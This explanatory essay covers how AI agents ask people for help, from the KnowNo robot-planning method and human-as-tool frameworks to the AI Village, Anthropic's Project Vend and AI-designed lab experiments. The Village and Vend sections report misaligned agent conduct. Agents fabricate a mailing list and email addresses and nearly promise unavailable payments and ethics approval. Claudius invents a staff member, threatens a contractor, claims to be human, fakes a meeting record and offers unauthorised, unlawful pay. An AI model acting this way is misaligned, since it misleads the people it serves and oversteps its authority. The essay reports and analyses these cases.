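### KnowNo: when a robot should ask

ARC's researcher had to point out to GPT-4 that it needed the worker again. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method that lets robots that plan with a language model decide when to ask a person for help. For example, if someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

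KnowNo first gives the language model a written description of the scene and the instruction, and the model writes four possible next actions. The software labels these A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is right and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. The researchers score letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends too much on its length.

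These scores are not reliable on their own, because a language model can give a wrong option a high score. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores into a set of options. The user chooses the coverage, meaning how often the set should contain the right option. The method then sets the cut-off score for including an option, using sample scenarios in which a person has marked the right one.

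Suppose the model's scores for the right actions in nine sample scenarios are, from highest to lowest, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The user wants 80% coverage. The method adds one to the number of samples, multiplies by the coverage and rounds up if necessary, which gives (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.30, becomes the cut-off. From then on, the set contains every option that scores at least 0.30.

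This works if new scenarios come from the same source as the samples. The right action's score in a new scenario is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine from the samples. It has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, and so of being at least 0.30.

Now the robot receives two instructions, and the model gives these scores:

| Possible action | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
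|---|---|---|
| A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| B: put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C: put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| D: put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For the first instruction, both A and B reach the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl to use. For the second, only A does, so the robot goes ahead. It would also ask if no option reached the cut-off. The robot has to ask more questions to be more reliable. If the user wanted 90% coverage, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.10. Option B would then reach the cut-off for the second instruction too, and the robot would ask a question that the person had already answered.

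KnowNo lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate, and the robot asks for help as often as needed to stay within it. Unlike the rule from learning to defer, KnowNo does not weigh the burden of asking against the value of a right answer.

Ren and colleagues used 400 sample scenarios. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-action tasks and four hours for longer ones. They made the cut-off slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the samples they had drawn. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sample sequence by its lowest-scoring correct action, so that the guarantee would cover the whole sequence.

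The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method, Simple Set, which adds options from the highest score down until their scores add up to a target. They adjusted the target so that both methods would choose the right actions equally often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with 50 trials per method. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

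| Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting food (75% coverage)** | | | |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | – |
| **Office kitchen (85% coverage)** | | | |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | – |

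Asking almost doubled the share of sorting tasks that the arm completed, and KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set for the same result. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials, partly because the researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. The arm had information about only some of the person's tastes, so it often had to ask where an item should go.

The kitchen robot chose a correct action often enough to meet its 85% target, but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, that the written description of the scene is accurate, and that the person answers faithfully.

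The guarantee holds even when a model judges its own ability poorly, provided someone calibrates it on suitable examples, but such a model asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which favoured the letters D and E in multiple-choice questions. With KnowNo it still produced the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help on 86% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only situations like the calibration examples. An agent that runs errands on the open web will keep meeting new situations, and no set of 400 labelled scenarios could represent them all.

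### Asking a person as a function call

The robot in KnowNo's experiments could count on an answer, but an agent that works in an office may have to find someone who is in a meeting or asleep. BoundaryML's *Humans as Tools* (2025), a session for software developers, covered agents that contact people through various channels for help, feedback or approval. It built on 12-factor agents, a set of design principles that includes contacting people through tool calls (the human-as-tool call).

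The simplest request for help contains only a question. In CodeSignal's *Completing the Human-in-the-Loop Workflow*, a programming lesson, the agent calls a function named "ask_human", pauses, and receives the answer in the same form as any other tool's output. The software library daimon adds an optional list of choices and an optional note about what the agent is doing, which can be important to someone who has not been following the work. An approval request in Vel's *Factor 7* states the proposed action and the reason for it. HumanLayer's *Human as Tool* describes a service that delivers such questions by Slack, email, text message or WhatsApp and lets developers give an agent several people to contact. In the marketplaces of 2026, agents can hire strangers with a similar call through MCP.

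Sometimes the developer decides when an agent must ask. LangChain, which makes the agent-building software LangGraph, explains how to put a pause inside a tool, so that a payment tool, for example, stops for approval every time the agent uses it. Cloudflare recommends human oversight for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Unlike "ask_human", a built-in pause works even when the agent does not realize that it is about to make a mistake.

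LangGraph lets the agent stop running while it waits. It saves the job's state and loads it again when the reply arrives. The reply becomes the result of the function call. The software then repeats the current step from the beginning, much as TurKit reran its programs. If the agent placed an order earlier in that step, it may place the order again, so LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the question or make them safe to repeat.

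MCP works in a similar way. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that software previously kept a network connection open, in common practice, until the person replied. Under the newer design, the software saves the state, closes the connection and can resume on a different machine. A tool may request input only while handling a call from the user's software, so it cannot interrupt the user at random.

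Prices, stock and policies can change during a long wait for approval, so LangChain tells developers to check them again before the agent acts on an old approval. GPT-4's expired CAPTCHA is an early example of this problem.

A LangGraph agent waits indefinitely for an answer unless the developer has arranged something else, whereas Vel's approval request has a time limit. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added the ability to ask users for input in its June 2025 version, whose designers warned that the feature might change. The current version suggests that the tool offer an alternative if the user refuses, and ask again later if the user closes the window without choosing. It requires developers to plan for both cases and for requests that fail.

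The main decision these mechanisms leave to the developer is what the agent should do if nobody answers within the time limit. It could ask someone else, continue with a cautious default or abandon the task. The right choice depends on the question. An agent that asked which font someone prefers can reasonably pick one, but an agent that asked for permission to delete a database should treat silence as a refusal.

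MCP also bars tools from requesting passwords or payment details through an ordinary form. They must send the user to a separate web page instead, so that this information never reaches the language model. ARC's researchers, by contrast, had put a password and card details directly into GPT-4's prompt.

### τ²-bench: talking a customer through a repair

Even if an agent asks the right person at the right time, it still has to explain what it wants. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated calls to a phone company's technical support. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, for instance by enabling roaming. But only the customer can operate the phone, so the agent has to ask them to check the status bar or turn off airplane mode.

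A second language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer and has 30 functions for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone. It follows the agent's requests but does not work out the solution. Some customers have one of two personalities. The easy one is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who asks questions, and the difficult one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered and finds technical terms confusing.

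The researchers defined a set of small faults, such as airplane mode being on, and combined them automatically into 2,285 tasks. They used 114 of these for the test and ran each four times. The agent succeeded if the phone worked at the end, which software could check from the phone's settings.

They tested four models released between February and April 2025. On the first attempt, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 did better in two settings where the customer only provides information, solving 74% of tasks for a shop and 56% for an airline.

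Barres and colleagues ran the phone tasks again without a customer to find out how much of the difficulty came from working with one. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with the customer than without, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower, which implies that the models completed about 52% and 67% of the tasks when they acted alone.

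The researchers attribute this drop to communication and coordination, which is mostly right, but the comparison changes two things at once. The agent that worked alone did not have to guide anyone, and it also started with a summary of the problem and a statement of what would count as success. Part of the drop may therefore come from the other agent having to find out what was wrong. The simulated customer also made a mistake in eight of the 50 conversations that were checked, and in three of these the mistake made the task impossible.

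Both models had trouble working out the solution as well as guiding the customer. In a third version, where the agent received the full list of actions needed and only had to get them done, they did better than in the ordinary test. When a task needed more than seven actions, they almost never succeeded with a customer. The gap between working alone and working with a customer was smaller on these long tasks because the models often failed at them alone too.

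These scores describe models from early 2025, not agents in late 2026. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* applied it to customer-service agents. For the airline and shop tasks, the paper checks whether the agent told the customer everything essential and whether the company's records were correct at the end.

τ²-bench makes the person's side of the work easier than it would be in practice. The simulated customer wants the repair, has time for it and expects no payment. Barres and colleagues also say that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, who may need an explanation in different terms.

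The benchmark is also a poor measure of whether agents ask at the right time. In most of the phone tasks the agent has to involve the customer, because nobody else can change the phone's settings. A few tasks require it to recognise that it cannot solve the problem and transfer the call to a human colleague. But the score for the phone tasks depends only on the final state of the phone, so an agent that makes the customer check ten irrelevant settings gets the same score as one that finds the fault immediately. KnowNo's experiments are more useful here because they recorded how often the robot asked for help as well as how often it succeeded.

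## Agents recruit volunteers and rely on helpers (2025)

In τ²-bench, language models played customers who needed their phones repaired. Two long-running projects in 2025 instead had agents work with real people. In the AI Village, a group of agents recruited volunteers for a public event. In Project Vend, an agent ran a small shop in an office and asked employees of a partner company to do the physical work.

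### A story reading in San Francisco

The AI Village started in April 2025 with four agents. Each had its own computer with internet access, and they shared a group chat where any visitor could post. AI Digest, the research initiative that runs the Village, first asked the agents to raise money for charity, and they raised $1,984 in 38 days. AI Digest then let them choose their own goal. According to its *Season 2 Recap*, they wanted to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious for a team of leading language models, so the agents added an idea someone had suggested on Twitter, which was to hold an event for 100 people.

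The agents worked on this for two hours a day, and some models joined or left during that time. The final group was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. On 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park to hear the story.

GPT-4.1, which later left the group, had written the whole story in the first few hours, but finding a venue took weeks. o3 was in charge of the search and assumed a budget that did not exist. In 26 days it emailed one venue, while Sonnet emailed three and Opus 4 emailed four. Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned the price was $7,500. The agents then looked for free rooms and tried the public library in Oakland, which did not answer their emails. The library would not have suited them anyway, because it closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays and they wanted to start at 7, according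 to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day log, summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

Opus 4 decided that someone should phone the library but recognised that it could not, because the agents had no way to speak or listen. Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to call. Asking for help was sensible, although o3 kept telling the others that it could handle the calls. Ten minutes later a visitor in the chat offered to phone instead. While they were discussing what to say, the visitor pointed out that the agents could book the room online. Two of the agents had recognised what they could not do, but they had missed the online option and nearly had a person make an unnecessary call.

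About a week before the event, the organisers told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a public park. o3 picked Dolores Park.

Publicity went wrong in similar ways. Sonnet made a sign-up form and announced the event on Twitter, but many of the links the agents shared didn't work until visitors taught the agents to paste web addresses instead of retyping them from memory. o3 also made up a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents copied this into their notes as fact, and all four spent four days looking for the list while several people told them it had never existed. Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up, until Opus 4 opened the form and found eight names.

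The agents also needed someone to run the event in the park. The organisers had told them this and had promised to send someone to film the event for a live stream. Opus 4 emailed two people from the sign-up list, and both agreed. But Sonnet had also posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo had already volunteered.

### The volunteer's account

Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. She explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was mostly curious, and free that evening, and was not trying to make the agents happy. She suspected that other people would ignore the request as spam or promise to come and not show up, and she takes her own promises seriously. She also thought it would be useful to have an example of a person treating AI agents kindly when little was at stake.

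She replied to the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event. Fifteen minutes later, Sonnet emailed her a good job description with the exact meeting place in the park, the time, and the expected audience of 20 to 25 people. Sonnet asked her to read the story aloud, hold a vote at three points where the plot could go either way, and lead a short discussion afterwards. It also said that the agents had a comprehensive guide with step-by-step instructions, but she never received it.

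When Schiavo did not answer immediately, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered sending an urgent follow-up. She then wrote to them three times in one afternoon, asking for the guide, offering to talk, and finally saying that she would be there at 6:30 the next day. She got no answer because the agents had finished their two hours. The email she quotes did not mention their working hours.

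Schiavo went to the park without a confirmation. At 6:08 p.m., less than an hour before the start, she received the slides with the story, two posters and a QR code that did not work. She had brought a satellite internet terminal because phone reception in the park is poor, and she used her earphones as a microphone for the live stream. During the reading, she counted the votes aloud so the agents could follow them. After the first vote, the slide that should have continued the story made no sense. She reported this in the group chat, and the audience waited while the agents corrected the slides.

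The agents had hoped for 100 people, and it is hard to tell how many attendees came because of the agents' publicity. Schiavo knew most of the audience, which included her fiancé, one of her bosses and other people interested in AI safety, although one person said they had flown in from Texas.

The agents wanted to thank Schiavo with a meal, and she asked for cheese pizza. They tried several delivery websites but couldn't order because they had no payment card. At that moment, a man from a running group picnicking nearby walked over and, without any involvement from the agents, offered the audience some leftover cheese pizzas.

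In a survey after the event, the agents asked about cake flavours for a second gathering. Schiavo offered to spend up to $100 of her own money on the cake and other supplies, and Eleos offered $250, provided that the agents sent a shopping list by Friday evening. She planned to ignore any absurd items and to bring napkins even if the agents forgot to ask for them.

Judged by the six questions in the first section, the agents did much of this delegation themselves. Sonnet wrote the request and the instructions and accepted Schiavo's offer. But the organisers had told the agents that they needed a facilitator, and Schiavo supplied the equipment. Nobody had to agree on a price or decide whether her work was good enough to pay for.

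### Later requests for help

In August 2025, the organisers gave the agents a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. AI Digest's *Holiday*, another of the AI-written logs, describes the first test. Gemini asked someone to photograph their surroundings and received a picture of a flower garden. The request worked, but almost any photograph would have satisfied it.

The agents' larger plan for the tool did not get that far. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the Village, describes how the agents started with a scavenger hunt and within five minutes had added buried time capsules, environmental sensor readings and a schedule covering 24 time zones. They spent two days failing to share a working link to the form where people would submit their data. After a staff member found the right link,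 most of the agents discovered that they could not type in the form.

In September the agents had to design and run an experiment on human subjects. They chose to study how far people trust AI recommendations. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that they first planned for 126 participants and 90 experimental conditions, and that Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for the sessions. The agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide, so the organisers stepped in. They suggested a simpler design and reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers.

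Sonnet then recruited people by email and Twitter, although it had made up most of the email addresses. 39 people completed the survey, but the agents had mistakenly left out the experimental condition, so the answers could not test what the agents had intended. The participants had done everything the agents asked, so checking the quality of their answers would not have revealed the problem.

By then, the organisers had closed the group chat to visitors. Binksmith says in *How the AI Village works* that the first agents needed visitors' help because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do. Newer models could manage without it, and the organisers wanted to see what they would do on their own.

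In February 2026, the agents' goal was to get a park cleaned. They chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, and asked for human helpers at both. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that nobody answered these formal requests. The agents had more success with articles they published about why parks get dirty. One volunteer said one of these articles had caught their attention. Another, Alice, offered to spread the word on the blogging site Tumblr and put together a group of four.

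The agents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park throughout their documents, which would have sent volunteers to a different park three miles away. They found this mistake themselves two days before the event, but they also put the wrong date in a calendar file. Meanwhile, the volunteers agreed among themselves, on the agents' public project page, to come on Saturday at noon. Alice joked that now the robots only had to work this out too. She had already cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative and sent the agents before-and-after photographs.

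Thirteen people had signed up by Friday, ten of them for Devoe Park. The agents had postponed the San Francisco cleanup because the city's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice. The log ends before Saturday, so it does not show how many of the ten came. According to the log, people seem to respond better when they choose to take part than when an agent formally asks them. That may be right, but the two approaches probably reached different people, and the log does not record how many saw the formal requests.

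### More capable agents, fewer helpers

The agents repeated their charity fundraiser in 2026 with newer models and raised only $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this mainly to a loss of human interest. The main donors in 2025 had been people who followed the agents. By 2026, followers could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel. The newer agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents.

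They also had less freedom to approach people. Binksmith describes a rule that an agent must get the organisers' approval for the recipient and text of a message before contacting anyone who has not written to it first. The organisers approve the message only if it offers the recipient something of substantial value. They introduced the rule because agents often overestimated how useful their messages were, or did not consider it at all. An agent looking for a volunteer would have trouble getting approval, since the request mainly benefits the agent.

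The two fundraisers can't show whether newer models are better or worse at getting help from people, because the rules, the chat and the public's curiosity changed along with the models. The newer agents clearly did more of the computer work themselves, and the organisers also began to use agents as helpers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help in 2025, the staff repaired its computer and talked with it. In 2026, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the staff instead asked the other agents to help Gemini and let them take over its computer on request.

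### Project Vend: asking for physical work

Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Vend in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, which later opened the AI-managed shop and café mentioned in the first section. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. It chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

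Claudius had an email tool for requesting physical labour, and employees of Andon Labs came to the office periodically to fill the shelves. The tool could not send real emails, and its messages went to Andon Labs, which also played the part of the wholesalers without telling Claudius. Claudius did not have to find workers, agree on terms or persuade them to come, because its requests went to people whose job was to keep the experiment going.

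Even this arrangement broke down on 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded with irritation and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it also claimed to have signed its original contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

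The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model could not wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Later it wrote a record of a meeting with them that had not taken place, in which they supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person.

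Anthropic does not know what caused this, but it notes that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, also began by telling Claudius that it owned a vending machine, and most owners of vending machines can visit them. The mistake matters for delegation because an agent that believes it can deliver goods itself has no reason to ask anyone else to do it. It may also believe it has already asked, if it remembers a conversation that never happened.

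Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better software for tracking stock and customers, a second machine in San Francisco, and new machines in New York and London. The business lost money less often. Claudius could research products with a web browser but could not pay for them, so it always had to check with a person before buying anything.

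Claudius came closest to hiring someone after an employee claimed to have seen several people take items without paying. It asked this employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ people and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

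This would have been a poor safeguard, because the CEO, Seymour Cash, was another agent running on the same underlying model. Anthropic had introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving away money, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The people reading the conversation were a better check. One of them also stopped both agents from agreeing to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids.

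The job offer was still a more independent act than the restocking requests, because nobody had asked Claudius to hire a guard. It thought of the task, chose the person and proposed the pay without checking whether it was allowed to. It had no access to payments, so it could not have paid the wage without a person's help.

Anthropic says that the agents in the second phase still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of difficult situations with customers. In a separate report on an experiment with robots, Anthropic describes the shop's contact with the physical world as "mediated by human labor". After the first phase, it had concluded that AI middle managers were plausible in the near future, because it thought that better tools and more intelligent models could fix many of Claudius's failures. The shop is reasonable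 evidence that an agent can decide what needs restocking, but much weaker evidence that it can manage people, because the staff of Andon Labs would have kept the shop running for the experiment however badly Claudius treated them.

### What friendly helpers add

Schiavo and the Andon Labs staff made up for what the agents left out. If Schiavo had followed her instructions literally, she would have waited for a guide that did not exist and arrived without an internet connection. A stranger working for a fixed fee could reasonably have done that, or could have cancelled when three emails went unanswered.

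Payment would have solved some problems. Nobody answered the formal requests for help with the parks, and the agents had no money to offer. Schiavo expected many volunteers not to turn up, and people who would lose a fee by staying away have a reason to come. But payment also gives workers a reason to overstate their work, and neither project tested whether an agent would notice. Schiavo, for example, had nothing to gain by pretending to have read the story, and she read it on a live stream.

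The best evidence on this comes from Project Vend's customers, who did try to take advantage of the agent. In the first phase, they talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free products, including a tungsten cube. In the second phase, while staff were voting on a name for the CEO agent, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for the same name, and Claudius accepted this without proof. It would probably also have believed a paid worker who said the shelves were full.

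## Scientists carry out experiments designed by AI (2025–2026)

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, AI systems designed laboratory experiments, trained scientists carried them out, and the systems used the measurements to decide what to try next. Filling Claudius's fridge, by contrast, took little training, and Claudius had no good way to check whether someone had done it. The scientists worked for the organisations that ran the studies, so the AI did not have to find or pay anyone. Like the man behind HustleGPT, they carried out the AI's instructions and also helped to run it.

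### Robin's search for an eye drug

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Robin coordinates three agents based on language models. Two search the scientific literature, and the third, Finch, analyses data. The researchers entered the name of a disease into Robin: dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in developed countries.

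Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a way of testing drugs on cells. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help the cells behind the retina engulf waste, a process called phagocytosis. After searching about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 drug candidates and ranked them in the same way.

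People then picked the five top-ranked candidates, looked up suitable doses and grew the cells. They gave the cells fluorescent beads to engulf instead of the material Robin had suggested, because the beads were available. They uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis they wanted, and Finch wrote and ran the code.

One of the drugs, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the scientists did so. Finch found that a gene involved in pumping fats out of cells was three times as active as before. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

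Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found only a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar except for a background correction that turned out to be minimal, so they leave most of the difference unexplained. The drug probably affects these cells, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The paper's abstract calls ripasudil a novel treatment, which overstates a result from cells in a dish. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests on cells taken from human retinas, according to an update to FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025). Nature Asia notes that the drugs would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

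Scientists also disagreed about how original the idea was. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran reports that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease. Others had suggested them for the wet form, and one paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helped cells of this kind. Robin seems to have connected published findings sensibly, and the experiment was worth the scientists' time.

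### GPT-5 and a cloning procedure

FutureHouse's scientists were free to adapt Robin's suggestions, so it is hard to say how much of the result was Robin's. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tried to limit such human input when they had GPT-5 improve a standard method for cloning DNA, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put the product into bacteria, which copy it. The method has worked better if more bacterial colonies grow with the right DNA.

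OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes five rounds of work on the joining step. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations, scientists carried them out and counted the colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed form, and people added only clarifying questions, though they postponed variations that needed ingredients the laboratory lacked. For the second step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in a single round, and the scientists took the best one.

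Together, the two improved steps produced 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA as the baseline, a standard procedure using a commercial kit. The new joining step was 2.6 times as efficient as the old one, and the new second step was 36 times as efficient. Most of the gain therefore came from the second step, where GPT-5 never saw any results. OpenAI calls that change "unexpectedly simple". The new joining step is more original because it combines two proteins that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had used together in a laboratory method. But OpenAI does not expect it to compete with the standard method for most purposes.

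The scientists measured each variation only once during the rounds. When they later retested the top eight, many of the effects shrank, although the best candidate from the fifth round held up. GPT-5 had therefore based some of its proposals on lucky results. The scientists reported their results honestly, but chance can still mislead an agent that relies on a single report from a worker.

### Google's DNA designs

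In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google had agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a particular protein. Each of the three rounds had roughly 1,000 designs and took about ten days in the laboratory. The table shows the share of new designs that bound to their target.

| Target protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
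|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin | 10% | 4% | 34% |

The drop for myoglobin came after the agents relied heavily on one type of DNA structure. In the second round, 81% of the strands that bound to any protein in the main comparison bound to at least one they were not meant for. An agent worked out from the raw counts that this structure was the cause, and the agents mostly used other structures in the third round.

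The researchers ordered the strands exactly as the agents had designed them. They did the laboratory work, matched the resulting DNA sequences to the designs, and returned the counts without interpreting them. The agents also suggested changes to the laboratory procedure, including having robots wash the samples to avoid stray results. The researchers recorded these suggestions but kept the conditions the same so they could compare the rounds.

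Cutts and colleagues also had two people independently test the third-round designs. Their measurements agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.84. In an initial yes-or-no test of whether each strand bound, the two testers agreed on 90% of the strands for myoglobin but only 77% for thrombin. An agent could therefore draw different conclusions depending on who did the work, even with trained workers and identical material.

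The rising success rates do not prove that the agents' reasoning was responsible. Cutts and colleagues did not compare the agents with a simpler search method or with agents that received no results, and they say such comparisons are still needed. They also switched to a more specialised system after the first round. All the thrombin designs had failed in that round because the strands' fixed ends interfered with the parts meant to bind, so there was an obvious fault to correct.

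### Replacing the scientists' hands

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis uses the contents of broken-open cells to make proteins. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, and software checked that the machines could carry out each design. Robotic arms and a track moved samples between instruments, and the measurements went back to GPT-5.

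*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six months. The scientists in the cloning study had tested 57 variations. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698.

GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this result. Halfway through, the researchers gave it internet access and the paper describing the previous best mixture. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance then jumped, but the study cannot show how much each change contributed. The comparison also uses the other team's published figures instead of a side-by-side test. The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes. On the robots' plates, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably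 because it got less oxygen.

The automated laboratory still needed people. They wrote all the protocols for the machines, and the paper credits eight people with loading supplies and doing manual experiments, eight with preparing cell extract and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. When GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical samples varied by more than 40%, staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed several solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Staff also bought the commercially available ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

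Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiments had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every test mixture lacked all the optional ingredients except two sugars. The software accepted the design and the machines ran it, though a scientist preparing the plate by hand would probably have noticed the error.

The cloning study allows a more direct comparison, because a robot and people both carried out one of GPT-5's early variations. The variation improved on the standard procedure 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies in total. OpenAI suggests that the robot may need to handle liquids more precisely, control temperature better and copy the finer points of how people treat the cells. The robot would have been good enough for choosing between two procedures, but a laboratory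 that needed as many clones as possible would have been better off with people.

Other automated laboratories also depend on people to set them up and to interpret their results. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents chose a research question and ran the experiment themselves, but people had built the apparatus and set the operating limits. Even when robots follow a procedure correctly, the results can be misinterpreted. Zhu and Cai mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials. A January 2026 correction to the A-Lab paper revised its claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.

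### Were the scientists only hands?

People carried out Robin's physical experiments, but Rodriques and colleagues exaggerate when they write that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Robin came up with the main hypothesis and the follow-up experiments, but it wrote outlines that scientists had to turn into usable procedures. Finch needed carefully written prompts from experts to produce reliable analyses. Experts had also compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and the researchers used the experts' choices to write the instructions for the model that ranked the proposals.

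OpenAI's similar claim about GPT-5 is more convincing because the fixed prompts gave people little chance to steer the model. Even so, people in all these studies made decisions that affected the results.

| What people did | Example | Did the study measure its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose which proposals to test | FutureHouse tested only Robin's top-ranked drugs | No |
| Adapted the instructions | They replaced the material in Robin's cell test | No |
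| Fixed practical problems | Ginkgo's staff changed solutions that were hard to dispense | Partly: it reported the variation before and after |
| Judged what was safe | OpenAI and Red Queen Bio chose a harmless system and limited the task | No |
| Checked the analysis | A person recalculated ripasudil's effect | Yes, for the same data |
| Decided what to publish | FutureHouse's scientists wrote the paper | No |

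Google's Co-Scientist, which produced the first round of aptamer designs, had similar help in an earlier project on leukaemia drugs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided that project and chose which laboratory experiments to run first.

People may also need to decide whether a result has another explanation. In the cloning study, the researchers repeated the new joining step without one or both of the added proteins, to check that the improvement did not come only from other changes to the procedure. The step worked less well, which supported GPT-5's explanation. AI systems often leave out this kind of check. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) had models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best model scored below 50 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without a test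 that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

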